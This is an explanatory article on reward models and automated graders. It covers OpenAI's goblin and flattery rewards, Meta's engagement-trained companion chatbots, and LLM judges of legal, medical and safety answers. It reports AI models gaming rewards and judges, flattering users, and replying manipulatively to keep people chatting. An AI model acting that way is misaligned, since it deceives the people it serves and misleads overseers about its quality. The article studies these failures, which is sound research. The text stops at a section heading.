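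Zhao and colleagues also tested a way to confine a habit by adding a KL penalty that holds the model close to a reference personality while it learns under another prompt. In a reinforcement learning experiment, the penalty reduced cheating on the reward from 42–55% of cases to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its accuracy gains.

### The repair

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, which made goblins less common in GPT-5.4's responses. It then removed the reward that favoured creatures and filtered training examples that contained creature words. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone knew why the goblins were appearing, so the post contains no results from a model trained entirely without the faulty reward.

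For GPT-5.5, OpenAI added an instruction to Codex to suppress the habit. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, bans mention of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the question. This doesn't remove the habit from the model, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and restore the goblin references.

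### A quirk to delete and a preference to limit

OpenAI could delete the goblin reward without losing anything it had wanted, but deleting the thumbs reward would also discard users' feedback on broken code and outdated instructions. In the invented example above, a weight of 0.5 gives the right result for all three requests and a weight of 1 does not, but the best weight differs by request. A developer could give thumbs ratings more weight where users can check the result and less where they ask for a verdict on their own plans or conduct. User approval was also a poor guide to such conversations on Claude.ai.

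Flattery is also harder to measure than mentions of goblins. A program can count a word, but praise is a fault only when it is undeserved, so the grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built must assess the user's claim before the response. The grader agreed with human labels on 92% of 299 examples and 93% of another 99.

Neither fault had to be rewarded explicitly. Rewarding playfulness can favour mentions of goblins, and rewarding supportiveness can favour unearned agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested the second possibility by searching for values, such as empathy and social harmony, that might lead a language-model judge to prefer sycophantic responses. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that either emphasised or suppressed these values. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasised them.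 Values picked at random had effects in both directions, so a developer would have to test each rubric to know whether it increases or reduces inappropriate agreement.

OpenAI's audit worked because someone had already suspected the right words. A developer who didn't know which words to check could compare every word in high-scoring and low-scoring responses to the same tasks. That might catch the next verbal tic during training, but it would probably miss flattery, which can use the same words as deserved praise.

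## Fifteen model versions trained for engagement at Meta

OpenAI traced both of its faulty rewards only after the behaviour had reached users. Meta published a more systematic record in a March 2026 technical report on its chatbots in Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, where people talk to characters that users can design themselves. About once a month from August 2024 to March 2025, Meta's engineers compared their reward models' predictions with what users then did. Meta's process for improving these chatbots, called CharacterFlywheel, aimed mainly at engagement, ahead of usefulness.

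The engineers produced fifteen versions of the underlying language model, seven before the public launch in July 2024 and eight after it.

### From users' chats to a new version

Each round of the process had five steps:

1. Engineers sampled conversations from the public and from internal testers, after filtering out unsafe material and identifying details.
2. Annotators compared responses. In static comparisons, they judged two replies to a fixed conversation. In interactive ones, they held the conversation themselves and chose between two replies at every turn.
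3. Engineers trained reward models on these choices.
4. They trained a new version from Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model. It first learned to imitate high-scoring responses, then had a small amount of direct preference optimisation to fix urgent problems with safety and style, and finally went through reinforcement learning.
5. They gave the new version to a random group of users for seven days and compared them with users of the current version. Each group usually had 10% of the traffic.

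The live test measured breadth and depth. Breadth is the average share of days on which a user engaged with the chatbots. An increase from 1.40 to 1.47 days a week, for example, raises breadth by 5%. Depth is total engagement, such as messages sent, per user who engaged at all during the week.

Depth can fall even if nobody uses the chatbots less. Suppose 100 people send 20 messages each, and a better version attracts ten more people who send five each. The average per person drops from 20 to 18.6, or 7%. Depth can therefore be interpreted only alongside breadth, which would rise in this example.

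The reward models scored a single reply to a fixed conversation, and reinforcement learning improved only that reply. Engagement over a week also depends on what the user says next and how the chatbot responds. Only the live tests checked whether better single replies led to more use.

### How quickly the reward models went out of date

Meta trained a new reward model on each batch of comparisons together with all the earlier ones. It then measured every reward model's accuracy on every batch, including those that annotators had labelled after its training. The table shows how the previous reward model did on each new batch and how its successor did after training on it:

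| New batch (2024) | Static, before → after | Interactive, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| October | 57.2% → 72.1% | 50.3% → 64.4% |
| November | 55.7% → 72.5% | 51.0% → 62.8% |
| December | 61.9% → 74.2% | 54.6% → 66.9% |

Two of the three existing reward models did barely better than chance on new interactive comparisons. Meta attributes this to the way live conversations change, with each reply affecting what the annotator says next.

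The September model's accuracy on static comparisons fell from 72.5% on its own batch to 57.2%, 55.8% and 57.5% on the next three. This pattern is better explained by differences between batches, such as which models wrote the responses or what people were talking about, than by a slow drift in users' tastes. With slow drift, the October score should have been clearly the highest of those three. Meta had kept its instructions to annotators nearly constant, so new instructions are an unlikely cause.

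Training on later batches barely improved accuracy on earlier ones. The December model scored 74.2% on September's static comparisons, less than two points above the September model. Each reward model seems to have learned much that applied only to the batches it had seen. A developer who tests a reward model on comparisons from the same batch as its training data will therefore overestimate how well it judges the next version's responses. Razin and colleagues found a similar gap in accuracy between a policy's own responses and those of other models.

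Engineers also ran a live experiment comparing two copies of the same model, one trained on prompts from conversations with the latest version and the other on prompts from conversations with earlier versions. Training on the newer prompts raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%. The experiment didn't vary the reward model, so it doesn't show how much an outdated reward model would reduce engagement.

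To choose fresh prompts, engineers first looked for difficult ones by picking those whose responses had low average scores, but this selected four times too many role-playing and romantic conversations. Those chats tend to be long, and the reward model gave lower scores to replies in longer conversations. Because scores aren't comparable across prompts, the engineers switched to prompts whose responses varied most in score.

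### Three annotators for each comparison

To find out how disagreement between annotators affects reward models, Meta had three annotators judge each response pair in a set from user conversations. It trained reward models on three versions of the labels: only the unanimous pairs, all three labels for every pair, or one random label per pair. It then measured accuracy on single random labels and on unanimous pairs.

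| Type of reward model | Training labels | Accuracy on single labels | Accuracy on unanimous pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores each response | None (baseline) | 59.0% | 66.8% |
| Scores each response | Unanimous only | 59.0% | 70.9% |
| Scores each response | All three | 58.9% | 70.6% |
| Scores each response | One at random | 60.2% | 71.0% |
| Compares two directly | None (baseline) | 59.1% | 67.1% |
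| Compares two directly | Unanimous only | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Compares two directly | All three | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| Compares two directly | One at random | 60.7% | 72.5% |

Training the first kind of reward model on unanimous pairs raised its accuracy by four points when tested on unanimous pairs, but appeared to make no difference when tested on single labels.

Split pairs hide much of the improvement. When annotators divide two to one, a random label goes against the majority a third of the time, so even a perfect predictor of the majority looks wrong on a third of these pairs. Suppose a reward model matches half the random labels on split pairs, and let u be the share of unanimous pairs. Then

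accuracy on single labels = u × accuracy on unanimous pairs + (1 − u) × 50%

The baseline figures give a u of about 54%. This is plausible because it implies that two annotators agree 69% of the time, close to the 73% for InstructGPT's labellers. A four-point gain on unanimous pairs then becomes a gain of about two points on single labels, which is easy to miss in a small test.

Dilution doesn't explain why the gain disappeared completely. The reward model may have become less accurate on split pairs, or the test may have been too small to detect a two-point change. The models that compare two responses directly did gain 1.5 to 2.4 points on single labels, which is about what would remain of their 5-to-6-point gains after dilution.

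Meta concludes that several annotators should label the test data but that single labels are good enough for training. Single labels save a lot of money, because training on unanimous pairs requires three labels for each pair and discards the split ones. The experiment supports using single labels for engaging conversation, but Meta cautions that tasks requiring factual precision may need stricter agreement.

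Testing on unanimous pairs also has a drawback, since it measures only how well a reward model predicts choices that everyone makes and leaves out every pair on which people want different things. A reward model could, for example, learn to ignore a minority's taste in humour without losing any accuracy on such a test.

### Version 12

Before each release, engineers calculated a win rate, the share of prompts on which the reward model scored the new version's response above the old version's. They did this separately for prompts from users' conversations and from internal testers' conversations. The table sets these predictions beside the live results, with 95% confidence intervals:

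| Version | Change in breadth (%) | Change in depth (%) | Win rate, user prompts | Win rate, internal prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.4 ± 1.3 | +3.5 ± 4.4 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| 9 | +1.7 ± 1.0 | +1.4 ± 4.5 | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| 10 | +2.1 ± 1.2 | +3.8 ± 3.5 | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| 11 | +4.5 ± 1.0 | +18.2 ± 2.5 | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| 12 | +0.05 ± 0.4 | −2.9 ± 2.7 | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| 13 | +2.1 ± 0.6 | +19.4 ± 2.3 | 58.8% | 57.3% |
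| 14 | +8.8 ± 2.4 | +11.2 ± 3.9 | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| 15 | +0.4 ± 0.5 | +5.0 ± 1.0 | 55.7% | 50.3% |

Version 12, released in November 2024, had the highest win rate of any version on user prompts, but depth fell by 2.9% in the live test. Breadth stayed flat, so an influx of light users probably doesn't explain the fall.

Meta's explanation is overoptimisation, which Gao and colleagues traced with a simulated judge whose scores rose and then fell. In Meta's account, reinforcement learning had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably. The 43.7% win rate on internal prompts supports this. The reward model scored the old version higher more often on those prompts, so whatever version 12 had learned did not carry over to other conversations.

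Meta also says that version 12 used too many emojis, and that it changed the annotators' instructions and the training data to correct this. But in one of its published counts, the share of responses containing an emoji fell from 20.2% for version 10 to 16.7% for version 12. The excess may have appeared on other prompts, or as more emojis within a response.

The fall in depth was only just statistically significant, with an interval from −5.6% to −0.2%, and one borderline result among the table's sixteen live results could be due to chance. The version with the largest predicted improvement showed no improvement on either measure, which is harder to dismiss.

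The reward model overestimated the gains even for successful versions. Before the launch, annotators preferred each new version to the previous one in 50.2% to 52.5% of comparisons, while the reward model scored it higher in 53.6% to 57.6%. On average, the reward model's win rates exceeded 50% by about five times as much as the annotators' did. Overoptimisation may explain only part of this gap. People choose inconsistently, which pulls their win rates towards 50%, whereas a reward model always scores the same response the same way, so a slight but consistent advantage can produce a high win rate.

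### The 65% limit

After version 12, Meta decided that win rates should stay below 65%, ideally around 60%. It also began to treat a large gap between the user and internal win rates as a warning.

The published results only weakly support a limit of 65% in particular. Versions 11, 12 and 14 exceeded it on user prompts, but versions 11 and 14 had the two largest gains in breadth and also large gains in depth. Applying the limit strictly from the start would have blocked these two releases, which were among Meta's best. A limit of 69% or 70% would have blocked only version 12.

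Meta says that versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, although its table lists a win rate of 68.1% for version 14. The claim may refer to win rates from the reward model that compares two responses directly, which were 64.0% for version 14 and 66.8% for version 12. Elsewhere, Meta says it aimed to keep win rates below 70%.

One failure is too little evidence to support any particular cutoff well. Only one release had a win rate above 70%, and its failure is statistically compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%. The two successes between 65% and 70% are compatible with a failure rate as high as 84% in that range. The data, the prompts and sometimes the training algorithm also changed with each version, so something other than the high win rate may have caused the failure.

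The gap between the two win rates separates version 12 from the others more clearly, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other version. It also makes more sense as a warning, because a real improvement should show up on both kinds of prompt, while a trick that works on familiar conversations may not. But Meta noticed the gap after the failure, and would need further failures to learn how often it gives a useful warning. Either rule is easy to apply, since engineers can calculate win rates before any user sees the new version.

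### Why Meta did not train directly on thumbs-ups

Annotators' choices were only one possible source of rewards. Meta also trained models to predict whether a user would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation. In a small study, these predictions agreed closely with the ordinary reward model about which versions were better. Meta nevertheless judged them unsuitable for reinforcement learning, because of four biases:

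- Users often skip the thumbs-up when the chatbot asks a clarifying question, then give one to the final answer. The thumbs model therefore prefers a long answer to a useful question.
- Users tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and good wishes are common. The model learns to reward flattery and farewells.
- The ratio of positive to negative reactions differs greatly between uses, such as romantic role-play and image generation. The model can predict reactions by recognising the use without judging the response.
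- A user who was already happy is more likely to react well to the next reply. The model gives too much weight to the mood of earlier messages and too little to the reply it is meant to score.

A policy can exploit the first two directly, by asking fewer questions and saying goodbye more often. The last two are less dangerous when training compares several replies to the same conversation, because the replies share the same use and earlier mood, so those effects cancel out. They still make the scores less informative, and a policy might exploit the third by making its reply resemble a more popular use, for example by turning flirtatious.

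The first two biases appeared in practice when the other Meta team, Han and colleagues, trained a chatbot to earn heart reactions. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. After training, the share of responses containing the word rose from 0.72% to 2.0% with the lower weight on hearts and 2.8% with the higher weight. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, the chatbot replied to a user's greeting by saying it had been nice chatting.

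A reward for continuing the conversation would give a model an incentive to keep people from leaving. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) tested manipulative replies to users who had just said goodbye. The most effective replies increased engagement after the goodbye up to 14 times, mainly by provoking curiosity or anger. Many of the users who stayed wrote only briefly, often to correct the chatbot. A reward model that predicts whether a conversation will continue would score such replies highly even though they annoyed people.

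Meta kept its models of user signals for a smaller role in the imitation stage, where their scores help rank candidate responses from several models. The ordinary reward model also affects the ranking, and the policy cannot keep adjusting its responses to the user-signal scores as it could in reinforcement learning.

Using a signal only for selection can still be unsafe, because repeated selection can change a policy a great deal. Han's team also used selection, keeping the best of four responses at each of about 10,000 steps, and its chatbot learned to say goodbye too often. Meta's more limited use of user signals is safer only as long as they have a small share of the ranking and are applied in few rounds.

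User signals may not be the only source of such habits. In another test, Meta's engineers removed all emojis from responses before the reward model scored them, yet the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps. They concluded that the policy was copying emojis from earlier in the conversation. Another explanation is that the reward model favoured a cheerful style and emojis came with it.

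### What the gains in engagement show

Meta reports that seven of the eight versions released after the launch raised engagement on each of its two measures, breadth and depth. The exceptions were version 8 for breadth and version 12 for depth. Six of the eight versions had a statistically significant improvement on at least one measure, and four had one on both. If every change had lasted, the eight results would compound to a rise of about 21% in breadth and 74% in depth.

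This is better evidence than a benchmark can provide. Meta assigned users at random, so a holiday or a news story would have affected both groups alike. The users were real, and most of the tests were precise enough to detect changes of a few percent. In direct comparisons before the launch, annotators chose version 2's responses over GPT-4o's 38.5% of the time and version 7's 46.2% of the time. The share of responses that violated a character's instructions, as judged by a language model, fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

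Some of the increase in engagement came from image generation rather than the reward models. Meta introduced image generation with version 9 and estimates that it raised breadth by 1.7%, that version's entire gain. In version 10, the chatbots began offering images unprompted, which Meta calls the main driver of that version's growth. Versions 11, 13 and 14 are the best evidence that training on the reward models increased engagement.

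The focus on conversation made the models worse at mathematics and programming. Version 7 scored 50.5% on a mathematics test, compared with 68.0% for the original Llama model, though mathematics scores later partly recovered. On a set of basic programming problems, scores fell from 86.0% to 66.6% in version 7 and 55.8% in version 14. Breadth and depth would not reveal these declines unless enough people used the characters for mathematics or programming.

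None of the published measures shows whether users were better off. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, coming back is better evidence of benefit than staying longer, so breadth is a better indicator than depth. Version 13 raised breadth by 2.1% and depth by 19.4%. People may have enjoyed those conversations more, or they may have found them harder to leave.

Engagement is a reasonable goal for a product that people use for companionship. A person who returns to a character every evening has presumably found something worthwhile in it, and annotators who compare replies on a screen can't know what. But the engagement figures would look the same if the chatbots were making people dependent on them.

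### What a week can miss

Researchers outside Meta can't repeat its live tests, but they have studied similar chatbots for longer. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues used the same base model as Meta, Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters, in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025). They made five variants, ranging from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship, by adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity. In a randomised trial, 2,028 adults in the United Kingdom talked to one variant for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

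At the first session, participants rated the relationship-seeking variants 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. This lead shrank by about 0.36 points per session, to 4 points by the twentieth, as ratings of the relationship-seeking variants fell and ratings of the relationship-avoiding ones rose. At that rate, a seven-day test with five sessions would measure an average lead of about 10 points, more than twice the lead after four weeks. Helpfulness ratings did not differ significantly at any stage.

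A longer test of engagement might not correct the error. Participants enjoyed the warm variants less over time, yet they became increasingly sad when conversations ended, and this sadness grew faster with the warm variants. Exposure to those variants also made people more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues describe this as a gap between wanting and liking. Usage figures reflect wanting, so they can stay high after enjoyment has faded. Four weeks of conversations produced no discernible benefit to participants' psychological or social health.

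The trial is limited evidence about Meta's chatbots. The researchers scheduled the conversations, so the trial does not show who would have come back unprompted. They also made the model warmer directly rather than by training it for engagement. Moderately warm variants were the most popular, so training on engagement might stop well short of the most intense behaviour.

Evidence of harm from heavier use is weaker. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users over time and found that people who used companion chatbots more at the start tended to keep using them more, and that this continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. The indirect associations were between −0.02 and −0.03, and there was no significant direct association. The study did not assign users at random, so some may have turned to the chatbots because they were unhappy. An expert quoted in Stanford Law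 School's *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* argues that time spent with a companion is probably a key sign of unhealthy use, but accepts that some people benefit. If so, a rise in depth could reflect benefit to some users and unhealthy use by others.

Meta has measured users' stated opinions in another product, Facebook Reels. *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a system that uses survey answers to recommend short videos. In a live test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.8% and engagement rose by 5.2%. Satisfaction and engagement can therefore rise together, and a company can check whether they do.

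The same check would take little extra work in the chatbot tests, because Meta already assigns users to versions at random. If half of users say their time with a character was well spent, about 10,000 answers per group would usually be enough to detect a change of two percentage points. Asking users again a month later, including those who had stopped using the chatbots, would help separate lasting satisfaction from novelty.

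## Automated graders of helpfulness compared with experts

Meta could give each chatbot version to real users for a week, but few developers have that many users. A cheaper way to compare two models is to have a third model judge their answers. This became standard practice after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested model judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-part questions about subjects such as writing, mathematics and coding. Excluding ties, GPT-4 and a person preferred the same answer 85% of the time, while two people did so 81% of the time.

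This result doesn't make GPT-4 interchangeable with a person. Asking more people cancels out most independent mistakes, but asking GPT-4 again mostly produces the same verdict, including the same mistakes. By the formula applied earlier to InstructGPT's labellers, 81% agreement implies that a perfect judge of the majority view would reach 89%, and GPT-4 fell short of that. The questions were also general, so the result is weak evidence about work that needs a lawyer or a doctor to assess.

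### Marking answers about fire-safety law

Chae, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Case Law*, collected 876 questions that people had put to South Korea's National Fire Agency, along with the agency's official answers. GPT-4o marked models' answers as correct if they were factually right and complete enough compared with the official answer. To check the marks, two of the researchers rated answers that GPT-4o itself had written:

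| | People: correct | People: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader: correct | 61.2% | 0.9% | 62.1% |
| Grader: incorrect | 10.8% | 27.1% | 37.9% |
| Total | 72.0% | 28.0% | 100% |

The grader and the people agreed on 88.3% of answers (61.2% both judged correct and 27.1% both judged wrong), a kappa of 0.74. But the grader marked only 62.1% of answers correct, while people marked 72.0% correct. It rejected 15% of the answers people judged correct and accepted 3% of those they judged wrong.

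For a user, the kind of error a grader makes matters more than its agreement rate. When this grader accepted an answer, it was right 98.6% of the time, but 28% of its rejections were mistakes. If the numbers of false acceptances and false rejections were swapped, agreement would still be 88.3%, but the grader would mark 81.9% of answers correct and accept 39% of the wrong ones. A fire-safety adviser could use the actual grader to filter answers, though some good ones would be lost, whereas the hypothetical grader would let through far too many bad ones.

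Many of the wrong rejections came from how GPT-4o used the official answer. When that answer was short, the grader tended to mark down responses that gave more specific detail. It also wrongly accepted some generic answers that left out a necessary detail, such as the ministry responsible.

People without legal expertise checked the marks using the official answers and the relevant regulations, and they agreed with each other closely (a kappa of 0.88). The matrix therefore shows how well GPT-4o agrees with careful readers who have an answer key. If an official answer was wrong or incomplete, GPT-4o and the readers may have made the same mistake.

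### When grader errors change a ranking

Suppose the grader makes these errors at the same rates for every model. The share of answers it reports as correct is then

reported share = 3.2% + 0.82 × true share

The reported share rises with the true share, so the models stay in the right order. A true gap of 10 points shrinks to about 8, which makes close models harder to tell apart. A developer who knows the error rates can also estimate the true share from the reported one.

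The ranking can change if the grader's error rates differ between models. Suppose model A gives long, detailed answers and is right 75% of the time, while model B gives short ones and is right 70% of the time. A grader that penalises extra detail might reject 20% of A's right answers but only 8% of B's. If it also accepts 3.2% of each model's wrong answers, it reports that A is right 61% of the time and B 65%, so the less accurate model scores higher.

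Chae and colleagues checked the grader only on GPT-4o's answers, so we can't tell from their matrix whether the grader's error rates differ between models. People would have to mark a sample of each model's answers to find out.

Changing the grader's task can also change the ranking. Besides marking answers, GPT-4o compared each one with the official answer and picked the better one. With the relevant regulations supplied, GPT-4o marked 59% of its own answers correct and 18% of those by a smaller model, Qwen3-8B. In the comparisons, however, both models beat the official answer about 17% of the time. For another model, Exaone 3.5, supplying the regulations raised the share marked correct from 14% to 47%, while its win rate fell slightly, from 15% to 14%.

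The researchers compared only the correct-or-incorrect marks with human ratings, so those marks are the better supported measure. A judge that compares two answers may favor the clearer or more complete one and give little weight to whether each is legally correct. Beating an official answer is also harder than being correct, so one measure can rise without the other.

### The Polish examination

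Poland's National Appeal Chamber decides disputes over public contracts, and candidates for membership must write a judgment on a sample case. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues, 2025), three language models wrote judgments for the 2025 examination with the help of software that searched statutes and past rulings. The official examiners marked these judgments, and GPT-4o then marked them using criteria from the official documents and a list of correct findings for the case.

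| Model | Total out of 100: examiners, GPT-4o | Use of legal provisions out of 30: examiners, GPT-4o | Language out of 10: examiners, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37, 88 | 0, 28 | 7, 8 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30, 90 | 0, 28 | 7, 8 |
| Bielik 2.6 | 8, 85 | 0, 28 | 3, 8 |

A candidate needs 50 points and no fundamental errors to pass. The examiners failed all three models, while GPT-4o gave each a high pass. GPT-4o also ranked Claude above GPT-4.1, reversing the examiners' order. The best and worst models were 5 points apart in GPT-4o's grading and 29 points apart in the examiners'.

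Karp and colleagues conclude that the grader "overvalued stylistic conformity and verbosity". The examiners' comments partly support this, since the judgments looked convincing even to them at first glance. But nearly all the difference in marks came from law and reasoning. For GPT-4.1, the grader gave 50 more points for substance than the examiners did, and one more for language. Polished writing may have led the grader to assume that the law was also right.

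Bielik, a much smaller Polish model, wrote a judgment so terse that the examiners found it hard to understand and gave it 3 out of 10 for language. GPT-4o still gave it 85 points, so style can't explain its marks. A simpler explanation is that GPT-4o could not tell whether the cited provisions existed and applied to the case, and gave credit for including them. The answer list would have helped little, because it could not name every article that a model might misuse or invent.

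The examiners knew they were marking the work of language models, which may have made them harsher. They said the faults were too obvious for this to matter, and prejudice alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 0 and 28 points, given that some of the cited articles did not exist. The sample is a single case with three judgments, so it can't show how often GPT-4o fails this way. A newer judge that looks up each cited article might do much better.

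### Breaking a judgement into smaller checks

Under the Polish criteria, the grader could award up to 30 points for applying the law correctly, which requires almost as much expertise as writing the judgment. A rubric can instead consist of many narrow questions. For OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025), for example, 262 physicians wrote criteria for each of 5,000 health conversations, such as whether the response tells the user to seek emergency care. GPT-4.1 then checks whether a response meets them.

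OpenAI tested the grader, GPT-4.1, by comparing its verdicts with physicians' on a set of widely applicable criteria. The comparison used the macro F1 score, which averages separate scores for "met" and "not met" verdicts, each reflecting both misses and mistakes. GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, where 1 is perfect and random guessing gives about 0.5. In five of the benchmark's seven themes, it scored higher than the average physician did when compared with other physicians.

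A language model can apply a narrow medical criterion about as consistently as an individual doctor. A score of 0.71 still leaves many disagreements, partly because the doctors disagreed with one another. The test did not check whether the criteria capture everything that makes medical advice good.

Automated graders can also mark simple questions poorly. In *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading*, Deng, Farber and colleagues (2026) had Qwen 2.5, an open model with 72 billion parameters, mark students' short answers to science questions. It matched the human label 76% of the time when it could choose only "correct" or "incorrect", but 57% of the time when it had five labels, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant". Kappa also fell, from 0.51 to 0.34. The model was generally more lenient than people and often called irrelevant answers partially correct.

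Errors on separate criteria can add up to a systematic error in the total. Suppose a judge misses 5% of the criteria that a response meets and wrongly credits 20% of those it doesn't. A response that meets six out of ten criteria scores 6.5 points on average, and one that meets three scores 4.25. The judge inflates both scores, but the worse response gains more, so the gap shrinks from 3 points to 2.25.

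Leniency of this kind is common. Gupta and Joshi report that a weak judge, compared with a panel of stronger models, made more false positives than false negatives on both medical rubrics (10.3% versus 6.8%) and scientific ones (19.8% versus 4.4%). On the harder half of a set of disputed criteria, the balanced accuracy of 18 judges ranged from 56% to 85%, where guessing would give 50%. The choice of judge can therefore matter a great deal, even with a fixed rubric.

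### What a rubric leaves to its author

A rubric makes graders look for the same things, but its author still has to decide what those things are and how much each is worth. Suppose a rubric for a question about headaches gives 3 points for recommending rest, 3 for suggesting a painkiller and 4 for listing warning signs. Even a grader that applied the rubric perfectly would give full marks to a response that did all three but suggested a painkiller that is dangerous with a medicine the user mentioned, because the rubric has no item for drug interactions.

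Training makes such gaps more serious. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, describes policies trained on medical rubrics. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the policy had not met grew from 39% to 65%. A strong judge prevented this growth and the policy learned to meet the criteria, but judges that did not see the rubric still preferred the untrained model's responses on 78.4% of prompts. The judges that did not see the rubric were language models with preferences of their own, so the result is evidence of a gap in the rubric but does not measure what patients would prefer.

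Rubrics work better for training when their writers have a good answer to refer to. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained on rubrics written with reference answers scored 35.9 on HealthBench, compared with 32.0 for rubrics written without them. Missing criteria also do less damage than wrong ones. In another experiment they describe, incomplete rubrics lowered a policy's score gradually, while rubrics that rewarded the opposite of the intended behaviour cut it from 23.4 to 2.9.

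One checklist-based judge scored lower than specialised reward models on RewardBench but trained better policies, so a rubric can be useful for training even if its judgments are less accurate. This fits the earlier finding that benchmark accuracy poorly predicts training results, but it doesn't show that checklists are better in general.

### Position, length and style

Judges that compare two answers often favour one position. Zheng and colleagues tested this by generating two similar answers to each question and showing them to GPT-4 in both orders. It gave consistent verdicts only 65% of the time, and otherwise mostly favoured whichever answer came first. Some inconsistency is natural when two answers are nearly equal in quality, but an unbiased judge would favour each position about equally often.

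Developers can remove this position bias by running every comparison in both orders and counting a win only when the verdicts match. This doubles the number of judgements and turns many close comparisons into ties. It doesn't correct a bias towards longer answers, because swapping the order doesn't change their length. Karp and colleagues cite surveys that found judges favouring wordy answers and giving different scores when the instructions changed. According to the surveys, larger models alone will not remove these biases. Reward models have similar biases.

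A reference answer may make a grader less dependent on wording. When Deng and colleagues paraphrased the students' answers, agreement with the human marks barely changed or improved slightly. Replacing words with synonyms lowered agreement the most, but some replacements changed the meaning or broke the grammar, so not all of the lost marks were mistakes. Adding words irrelevant to the question also lowered agreement.

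A bias that barely affects a one-off comparison can become serious when a policy is trained against the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers planted eight biases in judges, and policies learned to exploit six of them after 68 to 478 training steps. In other studies they cite, automated judges gave high scores to outputs with no useful content.

### Nine judges, about two votes

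Using several judges should help if they make different mistakes. Three independent judges that are each right 80% of the time give a correct majority verdict 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 80% of the time.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real judges fall between these extremes. Suppose each of *k* judges has errors with variance *s*², and let φ be the average correlation between two judges' errors. The average of their errors then has variance

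*s*² × (1 + (*k* − 1)φ) / *k*

The average of *n* independent judges would have variance *s*²/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent judges that the panel is worth:

*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)φ)

Kohli tested nine models from seven developers as judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as correct. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.18 independent ones. The first five were equivalent to 1.96, and adding more judges with the same average correlation could not raise the figure above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

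The panel's majority verdict was right 72.0% of the time, while a panel of independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. Judges finding the same items difficult explains little of this gap, because Kohli's 94% estimate accounted for how much people had disagreed about each item. More complex ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap, although Gupta and Joshi cite another study in which a method that models the correlation between judges beat majority voting on most benchmarks.

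Judging sentences differs from judging helpfulness, and some of these "errors" may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences. People had disagreed a lot on a third of the items. The models also chose "contradiction" too often, which accounts for about half of the wrong labels on items that all nine got wrong. They may have applied a broader definition of the word than the annotators did. But Kohli also tested the panel on RewardBench, where the judges choose the better of two responses, and it was again worth only 2.0 independent votes.

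A panel may still be better than one judge picked at random. On the main test, the majority verdict was 4.5 points more accurate than the nine judges' average of 67.5%. The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, did about as well as the panel, at 71.8%. On a second set of sentences, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best judge and beat the panel by 6.5 points. A developer would have needed human labels to know which judge to choose for either set.

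Disagreement within a panel can show which items need those labels, but most items would still need them. On the main test, the nine judges were unanimous on 319 of 1,000 items and wrong on 29 of these. The majority verdict was wrong on 280 items in total. Sending every split decision to people would catch about 90% of the mistakes, but they would have to judge 681 items.

Deng and colleagues tried something similar by running one grader ten times on each answer and withholding the mark when the runs disagreed too much. With two labels, the strictest threshold withheld marks on about 14% of answers, and accuracy rose from 77% to 81% on the rest. The marks withheld as the threshold tightened had been right only about half the time, so the method did identify doubtful cases. But the grader was still wrong on about a fifth of the answers it marked consistently.

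## Automated graders of safety and what they can certify

A safety grader reads a request and a model's response, then labels the response safe or harmful. Developers use safety graders to score tests, to find requests that make a model misbehave, and to block harmful responses before users see them. Many are language models fine-tuned for the job. According to *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026), Meta built Llama Guard 4 from a cut-down version of its Llama 4 Scout model, and OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train gpt-oss-safeguard to label content according to policies.

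A helpfulness grader that agrees with people 85% of the time may be good enough to rank two chatbots. Agreement is a less informative measure for safety graders because safety failures are rare. If 99% of a model's responses are safe, a grader that passes every response agrees with people 99% of the time but misses every unsafe response.

### The same content in a different style

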